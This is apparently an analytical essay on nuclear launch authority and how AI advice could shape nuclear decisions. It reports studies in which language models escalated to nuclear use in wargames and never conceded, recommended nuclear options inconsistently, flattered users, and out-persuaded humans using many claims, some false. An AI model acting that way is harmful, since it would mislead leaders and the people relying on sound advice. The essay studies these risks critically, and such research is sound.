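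**Consultation without a veto.** Lewis and Tertrais want Congress to require the president to hear advice but still let the president decide alone. This is the easiest change to fit into the present system. The advice helps only if it changes the president's mind. In the model, two independent authorisers reduce the rate of false launches to 1 per cent. To match that, advisers would have to make the president ten times less likely to err, and the experiments on group decisions give little reason to expect such an improvement. Consultation would still stop a president from ordering a strike through a duty officer before anyone senior had heard about it.

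The Arms Control Association also mentions a suggestion to give the Supreme Court a role, which it calls one of the more ludicrous ideas.

### The constitutional dispute

Opponents argue that Congress cannot take part of the commander in chief's power and give it to someone else. Lewis and Tertrais, who favour consultation, are unconvinced by bills that give Congress a role. They argue that once Congress has funded the armed forces, it has little say in how the president uses them, apart from its power to declare war. Knight-Boyle doubts that a second official's veto would survive a constitutional challenge, and considers it undemocratic to give a veto to an unelected official.

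Wellerstein calls the constitutional case for sole authority flimsy. The Constitution divides the war powers between the president and Congress, and its eighteenth-century text gives no guidance on where nuclear weapons fit in that division. He thinks officials developed the constitutional argument to justify an existing practice. A legal analysis by NTI describes the division of war powers as "notoriously murky" and sets out two ways Congress might act. It could require the president to get its authorisation before nuclear use, or it could prohibit or limit certain uses by statute.

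The constitutional case for reform is probably strongest where a nuclear strike would start a war, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war. It is weaker once a war has begun and the president is choosing weapons. Giving the speaker a veto has the further problem of putting a legislator into the military's decision process. Betts and Waxman try to avoid the dispute by presenting certification as a way to make sure officers carry out the president's real and lawful orders. They think even a contested law would help by giving officers who resisted a disastrous order some legal support.

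Knight-Boyle does not expect any president to accept such limits voluntarily. She concludes that sole authority may be the best available system as long as nuclear weapons exist, because nobody has found an alternative whose drawbacks decision-makers would accept. That conclusion is defensible for responding to a reported attack, but less persuasive for first use, where delay does much less harm and the remaining objections are about law, allies and who the second person should be.

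In a poll by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs and the Carnegie Corporation, published in August 2023, 61 per cent of Americans were somewhat or very uncomfortable with the president's sole authority. The poll does not show which alternative they would prefer, or whether they would accept a slower response to an attack. Markey and Lieu reintroduced their bill in January 2025, and Peters introduced his in May. Few members of Congress had signed on to such legislation when Dumbacher wrote. Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it passes them first.

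## Where AI advice enters the chain of decision

The American reform proposals concern who must agree to a nuclear order, but AI is more likely to affect what those people believe when they decide. AI advice is AI output that a human uses in making a decision, such as a threat assessment, a list of options or a recommendation. In *Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Operations*, Shanahan (2026) argues that the most serious risks may come from AI that shapes commanders' beliefs and speeds up their decisions, rather than from giving AI authority over the weapons.

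### Three kinds of software

Software already operates at nearly every stage between the sensors and the launch crews. Much of it is rule-based automation, which follows instructions that programmers wrote in advance and is too simple to count as AI in the modern sense. For example, according to Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, American warning systems generate an alert when the data meet preset criteria, such as a strong heat signature or a ballistic path. An engineer can trace the alert back to the rule, but any data that fit the rule will trigger it, including data from a training scenario like the one that got into the live system in November 1979.

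Engineers build a machine-learned classifier by giving a program many labelled examples instead of writing the rule themselves. The program adjusts its internal settings until it sorts most of the examples correctly, then assigns each new object a category and usually a score. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that the arms manufacturer Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024, which uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is probably a missile. A classifier can pick up patterns that no programmer thought of, but it is least reliable on events unlike its examples. The sunlight that caused the Soviet false alarm of 1983 might also have fooled a classifier that had not been trained on a similar case.

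Language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, are trained on very large amounts of text and respond to prompts with text. They can summarise a hundred intelligence reports or draft a strike option. Because they can produce almost any text, testers cannot check every possible output beforehand. Readers may also be unable to tell from a well-written summary what it has left out.

One system could use a threshold to trigger the alert, a classifier to label the object, and a language model to write the sentence that an officer reads to the president. People who disagree about whether there is "AI in nuclear command" are sometimes talking about different software.

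### From the sensors to the order

| Stage | Automation in the American system | What newer AI could add |
|---|---|---|
| Combining sensor data | Software merges satellite and radar feeds | Faster merging of more sources, including intelligence reports |
| Judging whether an attack is real | Threshold alerts, with a second type of sensor required | Telling missiles from harmless objects and warheads from decoys, and spotting faulty sensors |
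| Predicting the enemy's response | Not described | Simulations and forecasts |
| Drafting and ranking options | Software displays options and their consequences | New options, ranked again as intelligence changes |
| Briefing the leader | Automatic reports on the readiness of forces | Written summaries and answers to questions |
| Sending the order | Software composes the coded message after a human decides | Choosing the fastest and safest route |

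The middle column follows Saltini and colleagues. They infer many of the possible uses in the last column from official documents, because much of the system is secret.

The benefits are easiest to see at the warning stage. Agahi suggests that software could compare the heat signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or recognise odd readings as a sign of broken equipment. It might catch a problem like the faulty chip of June 1980. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* adds that faster processing could give leaders more time.

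However, if a single program combines the satellite and radar data before anyone looks at them, a fault in that program affects both, which weakens the two-sensor rule. Designers could reduce this risk by displaying the separate readings beside the merged picture.

Deciding whether a launch is an attack is harder than detecting it, because the decision depends on political and military context that AI may lack, as Agahi notes. Missile tests and space launches provide plenty of data on what a launch looks like, but a classifier cannot learn from real nuclear missile attacks because there have never been any. Language models might help supply context. In 1995, for example, a model with access to government correspondence might have found Norway's advance notice of its rocket launch.

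In *AI in the nuclear fight?*, Peters (2026) argues that AI could help leaders understand how a conflict might escalate, provided the decision stays with humans. Companies already sell broadly similar forecasts. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* reports that Rhombus Power has a $200 million US Air Force contract and that one of its products made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 were accurate.

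That is 78 per cent, but the figure means little without a measure of how hard the predictions were. If nothing happens at a military base on four days out of five, a forecaster who predicts "nothing" every day will be right 80 per cent of the time. A good record on troop movements would also be weak evidence that a forecaster can predict how a government would respond to a nuclear strike, a kind of prediction no forecaster has had a chance to test.

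AI is attractive for drafting strike options because it is fast. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, said in November 2024 that he would like to answer a president's request with options in "a couple of minutes" instead of a couple of hours (TWZ, *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal*, 2025). That speed could help a president who disliked every option in the Black Book and wanted a smaller strike. But lawyers and planners have to review a new plan, and drafting it faster does not shorten their review, so they would either hold up the plan or check it less carefully.

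Using AI to route the order differs from using it to advise the leader. Major General Ty Neuman, an air force planner, told a 2025 symposium that AI should find the fastest and most secure path from the decision-maker to the forces. He said a human operator would be unable to tell which of many channels an enemy had compromised. He also said that if the data were corrupted there would be no way of knowing whether the output was right, so a human had to stay in the loop. These points are in some tension, because an operator who needs the software to find a safe route is poorly placed to notice when the route it gives is unsafe.

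### Informing, recommending and deciding

An AI system *informs* if its output describes or forecasts the situation and leaves open what to do. It *recommends* if its output favours some actions over others. It *decides* if its output takes effect unless a person intervenes, or if nobody has a real chance to change it.

These roles depend more on the procedure around the software than on the software itself. One simple test is what happens if the humans do nothing. The fully automatic version of Perimetr that Soviet designers considered would have launched unless somebody stopped it, so its role would have been to decide, even though a leader would have had to switch it on. States may have reasons to move toward such systems. Schwartz and Horowitz argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026) that AI could make nuclear threats more effective.

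Most proposed uses are less extreme, and some are hard to classify. Suppose a program generates 200 possible strikes and shows the president three. Even if it presents them neutrally, selecting those three is already a recommendation. It is only a recommendation if the president has an hour and can ask for more options. But if the president has seven minutes and no way to see the rest, the program's selection is in effect a decision against the other 197 strikes, and perhaps against waiting as well, if waiting is not on the list.

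Human staff also leave out options, since someone had to decide what to omit from Jimmy Carter's single sheet. But planners make these choices in peacetime, after legal review, and a president's advisers can ask them to explain. If software drew up the list two minutes ago, nobody may be able to explain why an option is missing.

A second hard case is a system that reports a 97 per cent confidence that an attack is under way. This looks like pure information, but the number could mean several things. Suppose it means that the system flags 97 per cent of real attacks and wrongly flags 3 per cent of harmless events. If π is the share of suspicious events that are real attacks, then the chance that a flagged event is real is

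0.97π / (0.97π + 0.03(1 − π))

If one suspicious event in a thousand is a real attack, the chance that an alarm is real is about 3 per cent. If one in ten is real, the chance is 78 per cent, and if half are real, it is 97 per cent. The same alarm should therefore worry a president much less on a quiet day than during a war. The value of π, the share of suspicious events that are real attacks, is partly a political judgement about whether the enemy would attack now. If the designers built that judgement into the system, the president is relying on it, probably without knowing what it was.

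The number might instead be the system's estimate of the chance that this particular attack is real. To check that, testers would need a record of many occasions on which it reported 97 per cent, to see whether about 97 in every 100 were real attacks, and no such record exists. "High confidence" from a human warning team is vaguer, but it does not look like a measurement. If the procedure made some step automatic above 95 per cent, such as moving bombers or calling the president, the system would be deciding whether to take that step.

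The third case is a filter that removes what seems unimportant before the briefing reaches the leader. Filtering is necessary because nobody can read everything, and it helped in the false alarms of 1979 and 1983. But a filter can also remove important information. A short summary of the 1983 satellite alarm could easily have left out that the ground radars showed no missiles, a fact that helped Stanislav Petrov doubt the alarm.

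If someone knows that a filter has left material out and can retrieve it in time, the filter only informs the leader. Otherwise, it determines what the leader can consider. If it wrongly discarded the signs of a real attack, the leader would not know there was a choice to make. American officials promise that the president will always make the decision to use nuclear weapons. That could be true in all three of these cases, even if software had ruled out most of the alternatives.

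### What the United States plans and what it uses

Cotton's testimony to the Senate in March 2025, quoted at length in Hays's *On the Precipice* (2026), is the clearest official statement of American intentions. Cotton said Strategic Command "will use" AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making", while AI remains subordinate to human authority. He asked for data scientists and better computing platforms, and mentioned opportunities to "bridge the gap toward adopting" AI in the nuclear systems. This describes a plan, and suggests that much remained to be done in early 2025.

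The plan comes as the United States replaces analogue parts of its NC3 with digital ones. Hays expects the digital parts to make the system faster and more resilient, but also to create new weaknesses that hackers could exploit. Newer AI needs digital data, so the modernisation is a natural time to add AI.

Experts disagree about how far nuclear states have integrated AI into their nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems. In September 2025, Shanahan wrote that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures. That is hard to reconcile with Cotton's testimony six months earlier, unless "directly" excludes decision-support tools. A year later, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* stated that integration was under way. ChinaTalk's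 *Nukes and AI*, an interview with the former White House arms control official Pranay Vaddi, describes AI as starting to "creep into" command and early warning.

*Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) gives a less dramatic account, in which AI work on nuclear operations is "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to AI for planning, intelligence analysis and office work, though some nuclear work continues, for example on cybersecurity. This account seems the most likely, partly because some of the other nuclear uses that officials describe have little to do with a launch decision. For instance, TechRadar's *America's Minuteman III missiles could reach 80 years* reports that the Air Force wants a single AI interface for maintenance data now scattered over 60 systems.

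| Use | Date of the report or statement | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing false missile tracks | January 2024 | In development | Agahi |
| Strike options in minutes | November 2024 | A commander's wish | TWZ |
| Routing nuclear orders | 2025 | A general's proposal | TWZ |
| Cybersecurity for NC3 | June 2026 | Work under way | Scharre and Depp |
| Maintenance data for land-based missiles | August 2026 | Wanted by the Air Force | TechRadar |
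| Combining satellite, radar and intelligence data to identify threats | September 2026 | Announced plan | Agahi |
| Intelligence analysis and planning in the war with Iran | 2026 | Used in combat | Scharre and Depp |

The only entry that clearly describes AI in operational use is about a conventional war.

Some other evidence of integration is weaker than it looks. The New Republic found job advertisements for AI engineers at Strategic Command, including one from Lockheed Martin for work on the nuclear deterrence mission. These show that contractors are hiring, but not what the engineers have built. Saltini and colleagues think it "highly likely" that integration has begun, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic have arranged for the national nuclear laboratories to test their models. But the laboratories, which design and maintain warheads and study nuclear risks, do not run the warning system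 or brief the president.

### Other nuclear-armed states

Much less detail is public about other countries. All these governments keep their command systems secret, so their silence is not evidence that they have no such projects.

Russia has long experience with automation, but its Krokus warning terminals and Perimetr are Soviet designs that follow fixed rules. The Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* describes military AI accelerating simultaneously in the United States, Russia and China, but this claim is about armed forces in general, not nuclear command.

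China's nuclear command, control and communications system is simpler than the American and Russian systems and has less Cold War hardware to replace, so China could add new technology faster, according to Saltini and colleagues. China also has a reason to add it, because launching on warning would require interpreting sensor data within minutes. Neither point shows that China has put AI in its nuclear command.

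India and Pakistan concentrate their command centres near their political capitals, which worries Saltini and colleagues because one failure could disable a large part of the system. This concentration could also make an AI error harder to catch, since fewer other centres could produce a different assessment. Pakistan's "fully automated" support system dates from 2012, which is too old to be evidence of today's AI. Britain and France, together with the United States, promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions, but we cannot tell from that promise what software their analysts use.

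At a defence summit in Singapore in 2026, senior military officials from Pakistan, China and the Netherlands warned that AI was speeding up battlefield decisions so much that people could not assess a situation fast enough to act rationally, according to The Next Web's *AI eclipsed nuclear weapons as the dominant threat*. They were talking about war in general, but a conventional war that turned nuclear might involve the same officers and sensors.

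### Before anyone proposes nuclear use

AI can affect a nuclear decision without being part of a nuclear system. Many American NC3 systems also serve conventional forces, so an AI tool that the military buys for ordinary operations may process data that later reach the president. In his 2025 article, Shanahan warned that leaders may not know that AI has shaped their understanding of events. He wants analysts to disclose any use of generative AI, such as language models, in assessments that support nuclear options. Disclosure would take little effort, but it would be hard to enforce once several offices had each rewritten a summary.

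In the 2026 war with Iran, the American military used AI to analyse intelligence and identify possible targets, which greatly reduced the time this took. On 28 February a strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Agahi presents this as a warning about acting on assessments without properly checking the intelligence behind them. Whether or not software picked out the school, faster targeting leaves less time to find mistakes, including human ones. At a hearing in Washington in September, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can verify (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). In a conventional war between nuclear-armed states, a mistake like this could start the crisis in which their leaders have to decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

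AI may also make it easier to find an enemy's nuclear weapons. Shanahan considers this especially destabilising if it works against mobile launchers and submarines, because a state that expects to lose them has a reason to strike first. The American military uses the phrase "left of launch" for stopping missiles before they take off, by sabotage, cyberattack or bombing. According to The New Republic, the general in charge of Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, has said it will include such attacks, and Russia and China have jointly objected.

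A government that fears an adversary could use AI to find its launchers might authorise commanders in advance to fire them, or might prepare to launch on warning, which would leave no time for a council to meet. One state's use of AI could therefore weaken another state's multi-step system even if the second state used no AI.

Better intelligence can also calm a crisis. Rhombus told Politico that it had helped to de-escalate a flare-up between India and Pakistan by determining that what looked like preparation for nuclear use at Pakistani bases was not. The company has an interest in telling this story, but it is a plausible example of how AI could help. Such an assessment might have to be quick. In May 2025, a conflict between the two countries escalated within days to Indian airstrikes deep inside Pakistan, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction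 and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026). If software had wrongly labelled ordinary activity at a base as nuclear preparation, India's leaders might have had to consider striking the base before any missile was launched.

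## How people and models behave when AI advises on escalation

A false software report of nuclear preparations at a Pakistani base would do harm only if people in the chain of decision believed it. The effect of AI advice therefore depends on what the system recommends and on whether people accept it. Most experiments test only one of these. Studies of language models usually put the model in the leader's place, so they show how it would run a crisis but not how it would influence a president who consulted it. Studies of people usually involve much simpler tasks than a nuclear decision.

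### Models in the leader's place

This research began in 2024 with wargames in which five language models ran invented countries. According to Fujimoto and Benz (2026) in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, all five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions.

In February 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London published a much more elaborate version, *AI Arms and Influence*, in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear superpowers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the software occasionally replaced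 a player's choice with a more violent one, and only that player knew about the change.

The table gives the share of games in which each model went at least this far. Tactical weapons are meant for the battlefield, while a strategic strike would hit the enemy's homeland.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
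| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2's two all-out wars both resulted from the accident rule. It had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and a wider nuclear campaign in the other, and the rule escalated both. Gemini's one all-out war was its own choice, made within the first four turns.

Twelve of the games had a fixed final turn. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in all of its games with a deadline, but in only 17 per cent of those without one. Payne notes that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference. The deadlines did not shorten the time for thinking, so the result is not directly relevant to a leader with minutes to decide. They made defeat final, and a player about to lose had no next turn to worry about, whereas a real leader would have to deal with what happened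 afterwards.

None of the three models chose any of the eight options for giving way, which ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender, at any point in the tournament. If models also avoid concessions when they advise, a leader who asks them for options may not hear the ones that involve giving something up. The game may have caused some of this, since every match ended with a winner and players had little to gain from compromise. Nobody gave the same game to human players, so it does not show that models are more warlike than people. In the Nuclear Biscuit simulation, which involved no AI, about two-thirds of the human participants launched.

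### Models asked for a recommendation

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) comes closer to the adviser's role by asking eight models to recommend a course of action to a government. Specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. In the escalation scenarios, the model advised one of the nine nuclear-armed states and had five options: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. Each model answered every version of every question five times, which produced 380,560 answers.

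Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers on escalation. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8 to 22 per cent depending on the model.

These figures look very different from Payne's, partly because he counted nuclear use per game. His games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a model that used a nuclear weapon on 2 per cent of turns would do so at least once in about 27 per cent of such games. The rest of the gap presumably comes from his games' setting, in which an opponent was also escalating and some players faced certain defeat. Payne's games are the closer match for a leader who consults a model throughout a long crisis, and the benchmark for one who asks a single question.

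The models often gave different answers to the same question. All five of a model's answers matched for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A president with only a few minutes to decide would probably ask once, and would not know that asking again might have produced the opposite advice. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent of the eight models on escalation, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers.

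The advice also varied with the country that received it. On average, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers to North Korea, 20 per cent to Pakistan and 10 per cent to the United States. Some of this variation may be sensible, because these states have different forces and policies. Jensen and colleagues examined a sample of the models' explanations and found that a quarter of those written for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Variation with language is harder to justify. They also cite a study in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese instead of English.

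Jensen and colleagues also tested alarming language by adding sentences saying that the situation threatened the state's survival and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response. This raised the share of nuclear recommendations by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM, a Chinese model, but had no significant effect on the other five models. A briefing about an incoming attack would almost certainly contain such language.

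A more basic problem is that the benchmark did not include the option to wait and ask for more information, which would often be the best advice during a possible false alarm. Jensen and colleagues also had no human experts answer the questions for comparison. The benchmark measures what a model might tell a leader, but nobody had to act on the recommendations, so it does not measure what the leader would do next.

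### Whether people accept the advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested for it in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then got advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

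People who knew a little about AI relied on it most. The estimated chance of someone changing their answer after AI advice was 20 per cent for those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent in the middle of the scale and 16 per cent at the top. Few people scored near the top, so the estimate there is less certain. The figures measure how often people changed their answers, not how often they made mistakes. Many heads of government are probably in the middle, having used AI without knowing much about how it fails, but the differences are too small to predict how any one of them would behave.

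Soldiers may be less likely than the public to follow wrong AI advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the American army's officer academy, with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey, who had done the same task. The comparison covers only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. Across all of these rounds with AI advice, right or wrong, the cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent and the public in 9.0 per cent. When the advice was wrong, about 8 per cent of the cadets and 18 per cent of the public followed it.

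Both groups also appeared to reject correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, but that figure is probably misleading. Taken at face value, it would make distrust of AI a bigger problem than excessive trust. But the AI was right in only about half the rounds, so the figure would also mean that people rejected about nine in ten of its correct answers. The count seems to include participants who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues accept that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from participants' confidence in their first answers.

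Timing also weakens the comparison between cadets and the public, because the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was much more familiar. Still, the cadets sensibly switched nearly twice as often when the adviser had "undergone extensive testing" as when it was still in testing, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. A president could not rely on such a label in the same way, because nobody can test a system on real nuclear attacks.

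The aircraft task resembles a nuclear decision in its time pressure, but participants in the easier rounds could check the AI's answer by looking. A leader cannot see the missiles, so a nuclear decision is more like the harder rounds, in which a key feature of the aircraft was hidden. Kahn and colleagues left those rounds out because participants had no way to check the AI's answer. Horowitz and Kahn found that people switched answers more often in the harder rounds. The task also could not test whether people overlook a danger because the AI raises no alert.

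Military accidents show that trained crews can trust automation when it is wrong and reject it when it is right, even with lives at stake. In 2003, failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people. In 1988, the crew of the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it, according to Kahn and colleagues. They also cite a review of earlier research, which found that people are more likely to over-trust automation that is consistently very accurate than automation whose accuracy varies. Officers might therefore be least ready to question a warning system that had been right for years.

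Kahn and colleagues describe their study as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. Its participants were about 22 years old. Earlier surveys they cite found that soldiers trust AI in theory but have cautious views about how to use it, which is weak evidence of what they would do under pressure. A crisis game in which serving officers or ministers received AI advice would be a much better test. Jensen and colleagues call for this kind of research, on whether models' tendencies change what people decide in realistic settings.

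### Whether AI could talk a leader into something

People may also accept bad advice because it is well argued. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. In most of them, participants rated a British policy proposal, discussed it by text with an AI or a person without being told which, and rated it again.

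Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions by 8.3 percentage points compared with a conversation about something else. The AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. About eight hours of practice against the AI narrowed but did not close the gap. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at raising donations to Save the Children.

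The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it provided. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and message length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

The number of factual claims in a conversation also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, and participants were hardly more likely to suspect a partner who made more false claims. This is the most worrying result for nuclear advice, because a detailed briefing could convince a leader even if much of it were wrong.

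However, a president on a conference call would be difficult to persuade. A 294-word message takes over a minute to read, so a president could read only five or six in seven minutes, with no time left for anything else. AI might lose its advantage in a spoken briefing, which is limited to the speed of human speech, though the experiments did not test speech. Leaders know their human advisers, and Hackenburg and colleagues caution that AI may not out-persuade people the audience already trusts. They also instructed the models to persuade, which a government presumably would not do with a briefing tool.

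AI would have more opportunity to persuade the staff who prepare the assessments and options, perhaps over several days of a crisis. Five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline is reassuring for elections but less so for a nuclear crisis, where an AI adviser would need to be convincing only until the order was sent.

### Whether a second model would catch the mistake

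A leader's staff could check one model's answer by asking another. As with human authorisers, this helps much less if both tend to be wrong in the same cases, which could happen with language models for many reasons, such as similar training data.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on multiple-choice questions that both had answered wrongly. With three wrong answers to choose from, two models guessing at random would pick the same one a third of the time. The models agreed substantially more often than that. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models. A government that bought the two best models available to check one against the other might therefore get less protection from errors than it expected.

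*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the majority answer was right on only 84.3 per cent, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. If errors were independent, 15 models that were each right 80 per cent of the time would give a correct majority on more than 99 per cent of questions.

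Some patterns in these tests may come from their format. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, examined whether 24 models tended to get the same groups of questions right or wrong. Apart from differences in overall skill, the largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on one small model. Ali did not test how often models choose the same wrong answer, so the result does not overturn the other findings, but it is a reason to be cautious about multiple-choice results.

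None of these tests used missile warnings, and the classifiers that interpret sensor data are different software. The results are most relevant to language models that summarise intelligence or answer a leader's questions. In a real crisis, two such models would probably also process the same reports, which is another reason they might make the same mistake.

Models agree less about what to do. On the benchmark's escalation questions, 27 of the 28 pairs of models differed significantly in their patterns of recommendations. A leader who consulted two models could therefore get conflicting recommendations that were both based on the same false report of an attack.

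### Whether automated threats are more believable

A government could go further and let software make the launch decision, in the hope that an adversary would take its threats more seriously. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an early version of *Delegating Destruction* (2026), tested whether this would work. British participants imagined that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and threatened nuclear strikes on Britain and other European countries if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against its forces there. In one version Vladimir Putin kept control of the decision, and in the other he had switched on a system that would launch automatically.

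In a survey of 800 members of the public, an automated Russian nuclear threat raised the estimated chance of nuclear use by 12.3 percentage points. The description of the threat stated explicitly that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. A second survey of about 1,060 people left that sentence out. Participants still found the automated threat more credible, but it no longer made them significantly less willing to defy Russia.

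The third experiment, with 117 members of Parliament, is the most relevant to heads of government. The MPs put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 per cent whether or not the threat was automated, but their support for defying Russia was about 9 percentage points lower when it was. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for an unfamiliar machine that nobody can bargain with, or may have thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters.

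In their 2026 article on the experiment, Schwartz and Horowitz wrote that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down. Both claims are true of the first public survey, but only the claim about backing down is true of the MPs. The scenario also told participants that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was on, which removed a major doubt, since a real government might suspect a bluff.

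The MPs were deciding whether to defy a threat, a decision that a government could normally discuss for hours or days. They had no countdown and no AI adviser, so the experiment does not show how a leader would respond to AI advice during a missile warning. It suggests that a state might gain something by automating a launch, but its leader would lose the chance to stop a mistaken one. In the scenario, a false radar report of a NATO aircraft would have been enough to start a nuclear war.

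## How the same AI advice affects one decider and several

If an AI system wrongly reports an attack, the report has to convince only one person to cause a launch under sole authority. Where several people must agree, it has to convince all of them, which should be harder unless they all see the same report and trust it for the same reasons.

AI advice could change how sole-authority and multi-step systems compare. It can influence a single person, make several people's mistakes more alike, change how much time there is to decide, and displace human advisers who might have disagreed. Published experiments support parts of each argument, but most of them used students or online workers on tasks far from nuclear command, and nobody seems to have tested AI advice under different launch rules. Applying these results to a nuclear order is therefore inference, and so is the arithmetic about councils.

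### Influence on one person

AI advice helps a sole decider if it is right more often than that person would be without it and the person gives it enough weight. Nobody else has to agree, so both good and bad advice have their full effect on the decision.

In a study Skitka described in *Automation*, a report for NASA from about 1998, eighty students flew a simulated aircraft, some with an automated aid that told them when to respond to gauges and map positions. Students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of 100 events, and those without it to about 84. But of the six events the aid failed to announce, students with the aid missed 2.4 on average, while the others missed 0.2.

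Average accuracy is a poor measure of a nuclear warning system, because almost any system will correctly report no attack on a normal day. A leader with a good AI system might make fewer mistakes overall and still do worse in the one unusual false alarm that matters.

Language models also tend to flatter their users, which could harden a leader's first impulse. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested this with 1,500 participants and 30 tasks, such as investing, forecasting and sharing money. The chatbot gave 63 per cent more arguments for what a participant was already inclined to do than against it. But participants who leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together with the chatbot than without it. Of 249 researchers surveyed beforehand, 82 per cent had predicted that the participants would move further apart.

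Consulting a mildly flattering model might therefore make an eager president less eager to strike and a hesitant one more willing. Participants also grew more confident that they had decided well. *Devil on the Shoulder*, a more pessimistic 2026 conference paper, argues that AI decision support may bias leaders towards escalation, partly by speeding up decisions to use force.

*The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* argues that authoritarian leaders are freer to let their own biases shape decisions. Such a leader may have few people willing to correct him, so good AI advice would be especially valuable to him, but he could also ignore it more easily.

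### Several people with one source

If several authorisers all get the same advice, their mistakes may become more alike even as each of them becomes more accurate.

The model of independent errors needs one more quantity to show this. As before, p is the chance that each authoriser wrongly approves a launch on a false alarm. Let c be the share of those errors that all the authorisers make together. If n people must all agree, the chance of a launch on a false alarm is

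c·p + (1 − c)·pⁿ

The term c·p covers the mistakes that everyone makes at once. The rest of the formula covers separate mistakes, which cause a launch only if they coincide. If c is zero, the errors are independent, and if c is one, the council is no safer than any one of its members.

Suppose AI advice halves p from 10 to 5 per cent but raises c from 0.1 to 0.8. These inputs are invented.

| Who must approve | False launches without AI | False launches with AI |
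|---|---|---|
| One person | 10% | 5% |
| Two people, both agreeing | 1.9% | 4.1% |
| Three people, all agreeing | 1.1% | 4.0% |
| Nine people, all agreeing | 1.0% | 4.0% |
| Any five of nine | 1.1% | 4.0% |
| Any one of three | 25.4% | 6.9% |

AI advice makes each person twice as accurate, but it also makes three people who must agree almost four times as likely to launch by mistake. One decider launches on about nine times as many false alarms as three without AI, but on only a quarter more with it. Adding members hardly helps, because the rate cannot fall below c·p, which AI has raised from 1 to 4 per cent.

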